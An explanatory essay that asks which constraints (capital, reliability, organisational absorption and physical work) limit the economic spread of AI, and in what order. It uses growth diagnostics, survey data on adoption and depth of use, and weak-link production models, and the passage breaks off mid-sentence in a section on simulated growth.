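# Which bottlenecks limit the economic spread of AI, and in what order

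## What it means for a bottleneck to bind

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved rapidly over the past few years, while economic output has hardly changed. The usual explanation is a bottleneck, meaning that something other than the technology itself limits how much people can produce with it. The four main candidates are capital, the reliability of the systems, organisations' ability to reorganise around them, and the physical world. A further claim is that these limit output one after another, in that order. Testing either claim requires a definition of a bottleneck under which evidence could show the claim to be false, and development economics has one.

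AI capability seems to have grown much faster than economic output, though the comparison is loose because the two have no common unit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models mostly drafted under human direction, cites a scale that compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent on it, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. No large economy grew at anything like that pace.

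AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between machines being able to do all work and firms using them to do it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues report, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy those machines, was 2116. Different phrasings of a single milestone shifted answers by ten to fifteen years, so wording explains some of the 69-year difference, but probably not most of it.

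### Capability, use and the four constraints

Capability is what an AI system can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and depth of use is how much of the adopter's work the technology does. An insurer where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot has adopted AI, and so has an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI, but the second uses it more deeply. Diffusion is the growth of both adoption and depth of use across the economy.

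AI capability and adoption can move at very different speeds. In the macroeconomic model of *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), capability grows exponentially, while the share of automatable tasks that firms actually automate follows an S-shaped curve with its own speed and ceiling. The costs of checking the work, of liability when it goes wrong, and of fitting the system into the business stand between capability and adoption.

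The standard precedent is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption, according to studies that Sarma and colleagues cite. They doubt that the lag will be the same for AI, because software reaches users through the cloud almost at once. They point to ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months, though that figure measures adoption rather than productivity.

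The four candidate constraints limit the spread of AI in different ways. Capital means the money, and the chips, data centres and electricity it buys, needed to train AI systems and run them for many users. Reliability is how often and how predictably a system does a task correctly in real use. When it is low, people have to check the work, which uses up the time saved. Organisational absorption covers the changes in workflow, skills, management, contracts and rules that let a firm use the technology productively. Physical constraints arise where work needs hands, machines, buildings or materials, so software alone cannot do it.

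Each constraint allows some highest level of AI-driven output at a given time. Call that level its cap.

### The test from growth diagnostics

In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) tried to explain why countries such as Brazil and El Salvador grew so little after carrying out many reforms in the 1990s. They argued that a government can fix many real problems and still miss the one that is holding back growth. They proposed looking for this binding constraint by testing whether output rises when one constraint is eased and the others are held fixed. If output hardly changes, something else is limiting growth.

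The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose an economy suffers from several distortions, each of size $\tau$, where a distortion is anything that drives the private value of an activity away from its value to society. The effect on average welfare $u$ of a small change in distortion $j$ is

$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial\,[\mu^s_i - \mu^p_i]}{\partial \tau_j}$$

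Here $\lambda_j$ is the direct gain from slightly reducing distortion $j$, before side effects. The sum captures the side effects, which arise because easing one distortion can widen or narrow the gap between the social value $\mu^s_i$ and the private value $\mu^p_i$ of another activity $i$. These effects are very hard to work out in advance, so Hausmann and colleagues advise reducing the distortion with the largest $\lambda$, where side effects are least likely to cancel the direct gain.

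A large distortion need not have a large $\lambda$. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) gives the example of a huge tax on a poor country's aircraft industry, which could be abolished with almost no effect. Similarly, clumsy robots or slow companies are not necessarily what limits output today. Any constraint with a $\lambda$ above zero binds to some degree, but the argument about the four bottlenecks uses the word in a stronger sense, in which easing the binding constraint would raise output now and easing the others would do little.

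Nobody can run this test on a whole economy at will, but something close to it happened in El Salvador. Remittances from emigrants rose to 17.6 percent of GDP in 2002. If a shortage of savings had been holding investment back, investment should have jumped. Instead, domestic saving fell by almost as much as the remittances rose and total investment stayed about the same, so Hausmann and colleagues ruled savings out. The remittances also pushed up the real exchange rate, which tends to hurt exporters, but the researchers judged that effect too small to explain the poor growth.

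Without such an accident, analysts look for signs that a constraint binds. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists four from *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). One is a weaker form of the test, in which output should rise when the constraint loosens and fall when it tightens.

A high price for the scarce input is often the most visible sign of a binding bottleneck. Brazil and El Salvador both saved and invested little, so those quantities alone could not show where savings were scarce. But Brazil's real overnight interest rate was above 30 percent in 1998, whereas El Salvador had the lowest lending rates among sixteen Latin American countries in 2001, and its banks held more money than local borrowers wanted. This means savings were scarce in Brazil in a way they were not in El Salvador. For AI, similar signs would be high rents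 for chips or high pay for the few managers who know how to reorganise a department around the technology.

People also spend money to get around a constraint that binds. In the Dominican Republic, where public institutions were weak, closed resorts relied on private security and infrastructure, and tourism boomed. Similarly, a technology company might build its own power station, or a law firm might pay junior staff to recheck every citation a chatbot produces.

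Finally, those who need little of the scarce input should do better than those who need a lot. In the World Bank blog post *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn repeats Hausmann's example that the Sahara has many camels and few hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. If absorption were holding AI back, new firms with no old routines to change should pull ahead of established ones. If physical constraints were holding it back, the gains should be concentrated in businesses that deal only in text and code.

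Rodrik used the camels to warn that asking successful firms about their main problems may mislead, because they are the ones that have coped. Hahn was less sure, since a camel would presumably still worry about water. He suggested separating the constraints on existing firms from those that stop new firms from appearing. Surveys of companies that already use AI could mislead in the same way, because they leave out the firms that never started.

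None of these signs settles a case alone. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner take a Bayesian approach, in which each sign raises or lowers the probability that a given constraint binds. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, add that each constraint has to be judged against the others. They also show how an apparently clear test can fail. Schooling in Ghana expanded greatly after 1970 while income per head stagnated, so a shortage of skills may not have been what held the country back. But they also report that much of the new schooling in poor countries taught pupils very little. If that was true in Ghana, the shortage never eased. Similarly, a company that buys AI licences for all its staff and sees no gain may have eased the wrong constraint or none at all.

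Capital needs particular care because people so often suspect it first. Hausmann and Tapia reviewed more than a decade of such diagnoses and found that a shortage of finance is often harder to disprove than to prove, and that finance had often received more attention than it deserved.

### Four caps in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how one bottleneck can succeed another. Suppose output is limited by the lowest of four caps. The cap from capital starts at 2 in year 0 and doubles every year. The cap from reliability starts at 2.8 and grows by 50 percent a year, the cap from absorption starts at 4 and grows by 30 percent, and the cap from physical constraints starts at 8 and grows by 10 percent.

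| Year | Capital | Reliability | Absorption | Physical | Output | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | Capital |
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 4 | Capital |
| 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 9.7 | 6.3 | Reliability |
| 3 | 16 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 8.8 | Absorption |
| 4 | 32 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.4 | Absorption |
| 5 | 64 | 21.3 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | Physical |

The growth-diagnostics test can be applied to any row. In year 0, doubling the capital cap raises output from 2 to 2.8, where reliability becomes the limit, and doubling any other cap has no effect. In year 3, doubling the capital cap from 16 to 32 has no effect. In year 4, absorption binds, but removing that cap entirely would raise output by only about 2.5 percent, because the physical cap is just above it. When two caps are this close, the gap between them matters more than which one binds.

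A constraint that binds at the start gives way to another only if its own cap rises faster. If caps $a$ and $b$ start with $a$ below $b$ and grow at yearly rates $g_a$ and $g_b$, they cross after

$$t = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{\ln\big((1+g_a)/(1+g_b)\big)}$$

years, and the result is a positive number only when $g_a$ exceeds $g_b$. In the example capital passes reliability after 1.2 years, reliability passes absorption after 2.5, and absorption passes the physical cap after 4.1. A slow-growing constraint that also started lowest would bind for good.

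Faster growth is necessary, but it does not guarantee that every constraint will bind at some point. If reliability's cap starts at 3.5 instead of 2.8 and nothing else changes, reliability never binds, because absorption takes over directly from capital. The claimed order therefore depends on both where the caps start and how fast they ease. Capital must start with the lowest cap and ease fastest, physical limits must start with the highest cap and ease slowest, and reliability and absorption must be spaced widely enough for each to bind.

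Output in the example grows by 100 percent in the first year, then by 58, 39, 30 and 13 percent, and by 10 percent a year after that. As long as each cap grows at a steady rate, a change in the binding constraint can only slow growth, because the new constraint's cap always rises more slowly than the old one's.

Setting output equal to the lowest cap is an extreme case of the weak-link production functions, in which every task is needed. Under milder assumptions, adding more of the inputs that aren't the bottleneck still raises output, but by less and less. In AI research, for example, each additional unit of computing power for running models is worth less if that computing power grows much faster than the number of human researchers, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

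### The claimed order and its premises

The full hypothesis is that capital binds first, then reliability, then organisational absorption, then physical constraints. It combines claims that different authors hold separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power developers use to train AI models grows about fivefold a year, which is evidence that the capital constraint eases quickly. The long lag after electrification is evidence that the absorption constraint eases slowly.

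*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a formal growth model in which physical work is the last limit. It defines a task as a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it. A bottleneck in this sense does not have to bind today. It can be slack now, as the physical cap is in year 0 of the example, and bind later. The model assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks of this kind, which is what a sceptic would dispute.

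*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) comes closer to giving a full sequence. In its framework, finance enables infrastructure, infrastructure conditions capability, and capability makes productivity possible without guaranteeing it. But Herrera explicitly presents this as a conceptual structure, not a deterministic sequence, and robotics is not one of the four stages.

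As a falsifiable hypothesis, the claimed order rests on three premises. One is that the constraints are separable, so that each has its own cap. This is doubtful where constraints overlap. A data centre counts as capital, but it also needs electricians and transformers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* combines checking costs, which belong to reliability, and integration costs, which belong to absorption, into a single gap between capability and use. The side-effects term in the equation above is a more serious problem. Hausmann and colleagues argued that in Brazil a better business climate would have raised demand for investment and pushed interest rates even higher, tightening the constraint that already bound.

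Another premise is that only one constraint binds at a time. Lippolis reports that the economist Francisco Rodríguez questioned this, asking why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two. In their own country reports, the method's inventors often recommend working on several constraints at once. Year 4 of the example, where two caps are nearly equal, shows why they might.

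Even if only one constraint binds at a time, the order may be clear only in hindsight. Rodrik accepts that binding constraints change over time, but Lippolis argues that growth diagnostics, and perhaps any other method, cannot predict which one comes next. In the Dominican Republic, a decade of fast growth ended in the banking crisis of 2002. After the crisis, Hausmann and colleagues interpreted it as a sign that weak institutions had become more costly as the economy expanded.

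The evidence already points against the remaining premise, that each constraint eases independently of the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many enterprises struggling to adopt AI successfully, while the next generation of training runs may cost between one and ten billion dollars each. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut that investment sharply, so slow absorption could tighten capital. Herrera has the same loop, with expectations of productivity affecting finance. The invented numbers leave this loop out. By year 5 the capital cap is 64 and output is 12.9, so investors have paid for about five times the capacity anyone can use, when they would probably have stopped well before then.

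## How far AI has spread: adoption, depth of use and output

In August 2026 about four in ten American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but they used it during only about one in twenty of the workforce's total hours. In a survey of executives in four countries the previous winter, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firms' productivity. The spread of AI therefore looks fast when measured by adoption but slow when measured by depth of use or output.

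### Adoption

The main official source on AI use by American firms is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between 17 and 20 percent did so from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, a technology news site, reports a slightly higher figure from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

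Firms' AI adoption is hard to compare with earlier years because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The old question asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new one asks about use in any business function. About 9 percent of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports about 18 percent at the end of that year under the new wording. Poleg, who charts the series, marks the change as a break and warns against treating the whole increase as growth. Under the new question alone, adoption rose by about three percentage points in half a year.

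The wording mattered even more for large employers. *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an Economist article in Mint, weights answers to the old question by the size of each firm's workforce. It reports a figure of 11 percent, one point lower than before, and calls demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the new question and gives a weighted figure of 32 percent for November 2025 to January 2026. Employers can hardly have changed that much within weeks, so most of the difference probably comes from the question. The old question was closer to measuring depth of use, however, so the sharp fall The Economist found at firms with more than 250 employees may still show how little large firms had built AI into what they sell.

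Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, compared with the 18 percent that the Census Bureau found for almost the same months. Weighting by employment closes less than a third of that gap, and the mix of countries may explain some of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent adoption estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and point to differences in samples, questions and respondents' incentives. The most common use in their survey was generating text, so the 69 percent probably includes many firms that do little else with AI.

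Surveys of AI adoption also disagreed before generative AI became common. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed some of these earlier surveys in *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence*. One found that 68 percent of large British firms had adopted AI, while another found that just over a quarter of the largest American companies used it to produce goods and services. The OECD warns that differences in method and sampling limit such comparisons.

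Surveys of workers usually give higher figures for AI use than official surveys of firms. In the OECD countries with data for 2025, 41.1 percent of employed people used generative AI, though not necessarily at work, and 20.2 percent of firms used AI, according to the OECD (2026). One reason is that large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. For example, if only one of ten firms uses AI, and it has 110 workers while the others have 10 each, then 10 percent of firms use AI but 55 percent of workers have an employer that uses it. If half of that firm's staff use AI, 27.5 percent of all workers do. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports an OECD estimate that 52 percent of enterprises with at least 250 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 20 percent of all enterprises with at least ten.

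Firm size cannot be the whole explanation. About 41 percent of US workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen, yet only about 32 percent of employment was at firms that reported using AI. Some workers must therefore use it at workplaces that the Census figure leaves out. A few of these are government offices, which the Census survey does not cover, and the surveys also ask about different periods. But some employees probably use chatbots that the person answering for their firm doesn't know about or doesn't count.

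In August 2026, 44 percent of employed consumers surveyed in the euro area used AI at work at least once a week, according to InfoCom's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Greek report on research by the European Central Bank. On average, workers expected that only 46 percent of people in their industry would use it in five years. They probably underestimate how many colleagues already use it, and managers may do the same.

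### Depth of use

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, over two-thirds of executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours, which is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Their staff may use AI more or less than they do.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* provides better evidence on ordinary workers, from repeated, nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of employed respondents used generative AI for work, and that use took up 5.3 percent of all working hours. If users work about as many hours as nonusers, they spend roughly 13 percent of their working time with it, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Respondents estimated that AI saved 2.1 percent of all working hours, which comes to about 24 minutes for each hour of use.

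Adoption at work reached this level in a third of the time personal computers took, according to the tracker. But it may have stopped rising. The same series stood at about 41 percent in November 2025 and was no higher nine months later. The samples are too small to rule out a modest increase, and a plateau could be temporary. If it lasts, most further diffusion among American workers will have to come from current users applying AI to more of their work.

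The OECD finds the same contrast between occasional and intensive use across a much larger set of countries. Its *Economic Outlook* of December 2026, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'*, calls AI use "shallow". In most OECD and G20 countries, between 60 and 75 percent of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent use it for work every day. According to the Nigerian business news site Nairametrics, the data come from a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, which the OECD developed with Google and the polling company Ipsos.

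The 10 percent figure seems to be a share of all adults, including those who are retired or out of work. If six in ten adults have a job, that would be at most about 17 percent of workers, still far below the roughly 40 percent who use AI at work at all. Daily use can also mean as little as one question to a chatbot.

Nairametrics reports that the OECD found many firms that adopt AI use basic off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks, and only a small proportion have more complex, customised systems. The OECD considers intensive use in production fairly low but rising rapidly. The gap in adoption between firms with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than 50 widened from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

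### Output

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment, and 89 percent reported no effect on labour productivity, defined as sales per employee. A small percentage reported that productivity had risen.

The OECD survey *The employment impact of AI* reports no widespread displacement of workers by AI across 14 countries. According to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian news report on the survey, 11 percent of firms that used AI had cut staff over the past year, compared with 12 percent of firms that didn't use it. This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because firms that adopt it differ from those that don't in many other ways.

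Workers who report saving time and executives who see no gain could both be right. A saving of about 2 percent of hours is hard to detect in sales per employee, which changes for many other reasons. Workers may also use the saved time to do better work that brings in no extra sales, or to take longer breaks. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article that appeared in The Nightly, similarly notes that some data assume all the saved time goes to productive use.

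The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, while reducing employment by 0.7 percent. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from producing the same amount with fewer people. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

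It is unclear how far to trust these forecasts. American firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed, over 20 percent expected in late 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21 percent were. In 2023, businesses expected the share of users to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. But a firm has less control over its productivity than over whether it adopts a technology. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

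Estimates for whole economies are of a similar size. The OECD's December outlook estimates that adoption to date could raise annual growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by labour and capital, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The OECD says these potential gains have yet to show up fully in economic data.

American workers report time savings of 2.1 percent, which can be used as a rough check on the OECD's range. If all the saved time had gone into extra work of the same kind, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI. That is between 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points a year over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, near the top of the range. The true effect is probably lower, since some of the time surely went to other things.

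Forecasts for the next decade depend heavily on which adoption figure the forecaster starts from. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* combines the gains that studies find on individual tasks, the share of economic activity exposed to AI, and likely future adoption. It estimates that AI will add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries. The simplest version of such a calculation multiplies the three inputs. With invented numbers, a 30 percent gain on tasks that make up 30 percent of the economy, at firms that account for 40 percent of it, gives

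$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.036,$$

or about 3.6 percent over the whole period. Starting from 69 percent adoption instead of 18 would make the result almost four times as large. This is one reason why harmonising the adoption measures across countries was a main step in the G7 study. Depth matters just as much, because a firm that uses AI on a tenth of the suitable tasks gets roughly a tenth of the gain.

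The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* describes how hard it still is to find clear signs of AI in official productivity statistics, and points to uneven adoption and the need for complementary investment. Firms may even look less productive at first while they make such investments, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve.

Strong growth during an investment boom is weak evidence that AI has spread, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them productively. According to Dir.bg's *ОИСР* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, the OECD says AI investment is supporting world growth but expects American growth to slow from 2.5 percent in 2026 to 2.2 percent in 2028. That 0.3-point change is as large as a typical estimate of AI's effect, so ordinary movements in the economy could easily hide that effect.

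### Revenue as a measure of diffusion

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to unaudited company figures reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) put it near $70 billion, but that figure is much less certain because it comes from unnamed sources. If that figure is right, revenue grew more than tenfold in about two years. Even so, OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets, according to a December 2026 Wall Street Journal report relayed by Dir.bg.

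Revenue is a better measure of depth of use than of adoption. Worker adoption in the United States was about the same in August 2026 as in November 2025. If OpenAI's revenue rose as reported, it probably either sold more use to each customer or gained customers elsewhere. Heavy use by a small group, such as software developers, could produce much of the growth without changing how most people work.

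Revenue is a much weaker measure of output. It records what buyers pay, and a firm may get far more or far less value than that. It leaves out people who use free versions and includes subscriptions unrelated to work. The OECD also describes "complex circular financing arrangements" in which AI firms invest in, lend to and buy from one another, so some sales within the industry may reflect investors' money more than demand from the wider economy. Even $70 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, so revenue could grow tenfold with almost no visible change in GDP.

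### Wide, shallow use

Many people have started using AI, but most of them do not use it for much of their work. The obstacles to starting seem to differ from the obstacles to benefiting. In the euro area, workers who did not use AI often mentioned a lack of skills or worries about privacy and security, according to InfoCom. Among users who got the same amount of work done or less, the most common reason was the time spent checking or correcting the results. About 56 percent of users said they got more work done, so checking does not cancel the benefit for everyone.

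Smaller businesses also report limited finance, digital infrastructure and skills, according to IT-Online, and firms struggle to fit AI into their existing systems. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, as would be expected if old routines slowed adoption. But larger firms also use it more, and neither finding shows who gains from it.

These answers include capital, reliability and organisational absorption, but they do not show which is the binding constraint. According to the OECD, the effect on output is weak because better performance on one task need not make a whole business more productive when other tasks still limit what it can produce.

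## Why one slow task can hold back the whole economy

Economists have studied how slowly improving tasks hold back output since at least the 1960s, when William Baumol asked why some services keep getting more expensive. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay still has to roughly keep up with pay elsewhere, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying the slowly improving services, a growing share of their spending goes to them, and overall growth slows towards the rate at which those services improve.

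In 1993 Michael Kremer described production as a series of tasks in which a single failure can ruin the product. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the name of his O-ring model to the gasket involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. In the model's simplest form, the value of output depends on the probability that workers do every task correctly. If a product needs ten tasks and workers get each one right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products work. If they get one task right only half the time, about 46 percent work, and perfecting the other nine would raise that to only 50 percent.

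### Unlimited output of one task

A weak-link production function puts both ideas into one formula. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this version:

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma<1$$

$Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $\alpha_i$ is that task's importance. The integral adds up all the tasks, which lie on a line from 0 to 1. $Z$ stands for anything else that raises output, such as better product quality. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below one, tasks substitute poorly for each other and the exponent inside the integral is negative. A task that workers or machines do in vast amounts then adds almost nothing to the sum, while a scarce task makes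 the sum large. The outer exponent is also negative, so a large sum means low output.

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, writing and building, and starts with one unit of each. The table shows total output as writing increases while building stays at one unit.

| $\sigma$ | 1 unit of writing | 2 units | 10 units | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
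| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | Unlimited |

When $\sigma$ is 0.3, doubling the amount of writing raises output by 25 percent, but increasing it further, even to infinity, adds at most another 8 percent. Output can grow without limit only if $\sigma$ is at least one.

The same formula shows what would happen if AI made a whole group of tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share $s$ of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

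$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

In his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones applied this to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. He concluded that unlimited software would make the country only 2 percent richer. This assumes $\sigma$ is 0.5. At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti use in their paper, the gain is less than 1 percent.

They also tried a much larger group of tasks, everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they assumed accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited productivity in those tasks would raise output by 18 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.3 and by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and would more than triple output if it is 0.75. These calculations leave out any inventions that the extra cognitive work might produce, including better machines for the remaining tasks. AI optimists expect much of the growth to come from those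 inventions.

$\sigma$ therefore matters a great deal, but nobody can observe it directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. This elasticity should be higher than $\sigma$, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks, so it sets an upper limit on $\sigma$. A review of many studies puts the capital-labour elasticity at 0.3 on average, and two more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7.

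Spending on computers is more direct evidence that $\sigma$ is below one. A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent in recent years. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have bought so much of it that its share rose. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

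### Several constraints at once

In the four-cap example, $\sigma$ is zero, so exactly one constraint binds at a time, apart from ties. At any higher value, several constraints matter at once.

In this example, an economy has four equally important inputs, in amounts of 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 units. The table shows how much output rises, in percent, if the economy gets 1 percent more of one input.

| Units of the input | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
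|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 2 | under 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 4 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

When $\sigma$ is 0.1, it is accurate enough to speak of a single binding constraint. At 0.3, the scarcest input matters most, but easing the next one has about two-fifths as much effect. At 0.5, a government or company that worked only on the scarcest input would miss more than half of the possible gains. However, these estimates of $\sigma$ are for tasks, and nobody seems to have measured how easily AI's four constraints replace one another. Some constraints can partly make up for others. A firm can pay people to check an unreliable system's work, but buying more chips cannot replace the physical work of rewiring a house.

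In competitive markets, the numbers in this table are also each input's share of income. In the two-task economy with $\sigma$ at 0.3, building earns half of all income at first, 83 percent once writing has doubled, and more than 99 percent once there is ten times as much. This is why Jones expects weak links to earn high returns. It also strengthens the case for the first section's advice to look for high prices, because the scarce input's price rises even though its quantity stays the same.

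An input's share of income can also rise when the input is not scarce. Capital's share, for example, can rise because machines take over tasks that people used to do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks complement each other, this effect outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share grows even as capital becomes more productive. Spending on chips could therefore rise because chips are scarce or because firms use them for more kinds of work.

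### Where the gains from automation come from

Jones and Tonetti allow either people or machines to do any task. Tasks cannot easily replace each other in their model, but within a task a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. Firms automate task $i$ when the machine does at least as much per dollar:

$$\frac{\psi_{ki}}{r} \geq \frac{\psi_{\ell i}}{w}$$

Here $\psi_{ki}$ and $\psi_{\ell i}$ are the amounts of the task that a unit of capital and a unit of labour can do, $r$ is the cost of using a unit of capital, and $w$ is the wage.

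Suppose a clerk earns \$30 an hour and processes 10 insurance claims an hour, at \$3 each. A machine that costs \$20 an hour and processes 5 claims an hour is more expensive, at \$4 each. Once the machine improves to about 6.7 claims an hour, the costs are equal and the insurer may as well switch, though it saves nothing at that point. It saves money later, when the machine processes 20 claims an hour at \$1 each and the clerk would probably still cost about \$3 a claim.

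Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti write the growth of multifactor productivity as

$$g = g_Z + g_\ell + s_K\,(g_k - g_\ell)$$

where $g_\ell$ and $g_k$ are the average rates at which people and machines get better at their tasks, $g_Z$ is the growth of $Z$, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, they estimate that $g_Z + g_\ell$ was at most $-0.1$ percent a year and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With capital's share at 0.35, this gives about 1.2 percent a year, which matches the official figure.

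They then asked what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines and people had kept improving at their actual rates. At least 87 percent of private-business productivity growth to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, and the gains from better machines would have shrunk with it.

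The 87 percent figure depends on several assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if $\sigma$ is 0.1. Freezing automation in 1987 instead of 1950 removes 50 percent of growth in retail and software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarized an earlier version of the paper and put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The counterfactual also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast with no new tasks to use them for. Jones and Tonetti accept that this might not be true.

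The weakest part is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". If automation really happened at half this pace, the estimated minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and they give no figure for lost growth in that case. The finding that machines improve much faster than people therefore relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates.

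### Two simulated futures

Aghion, Jones and Jones had already shown in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automates research, unless AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. They took the pace of automation as given, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model it depends on research. This creates a feedback loop in which automation raises output, part of that output funds research, and research improves the machines, making more automation worthwhile.

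They simulated this loop at two speeds. In the slower simulation, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the private-business estimates. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the faster simulation, the gap is 9.5 percentage points, as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

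Whether growth explodes depends roughly on the size of

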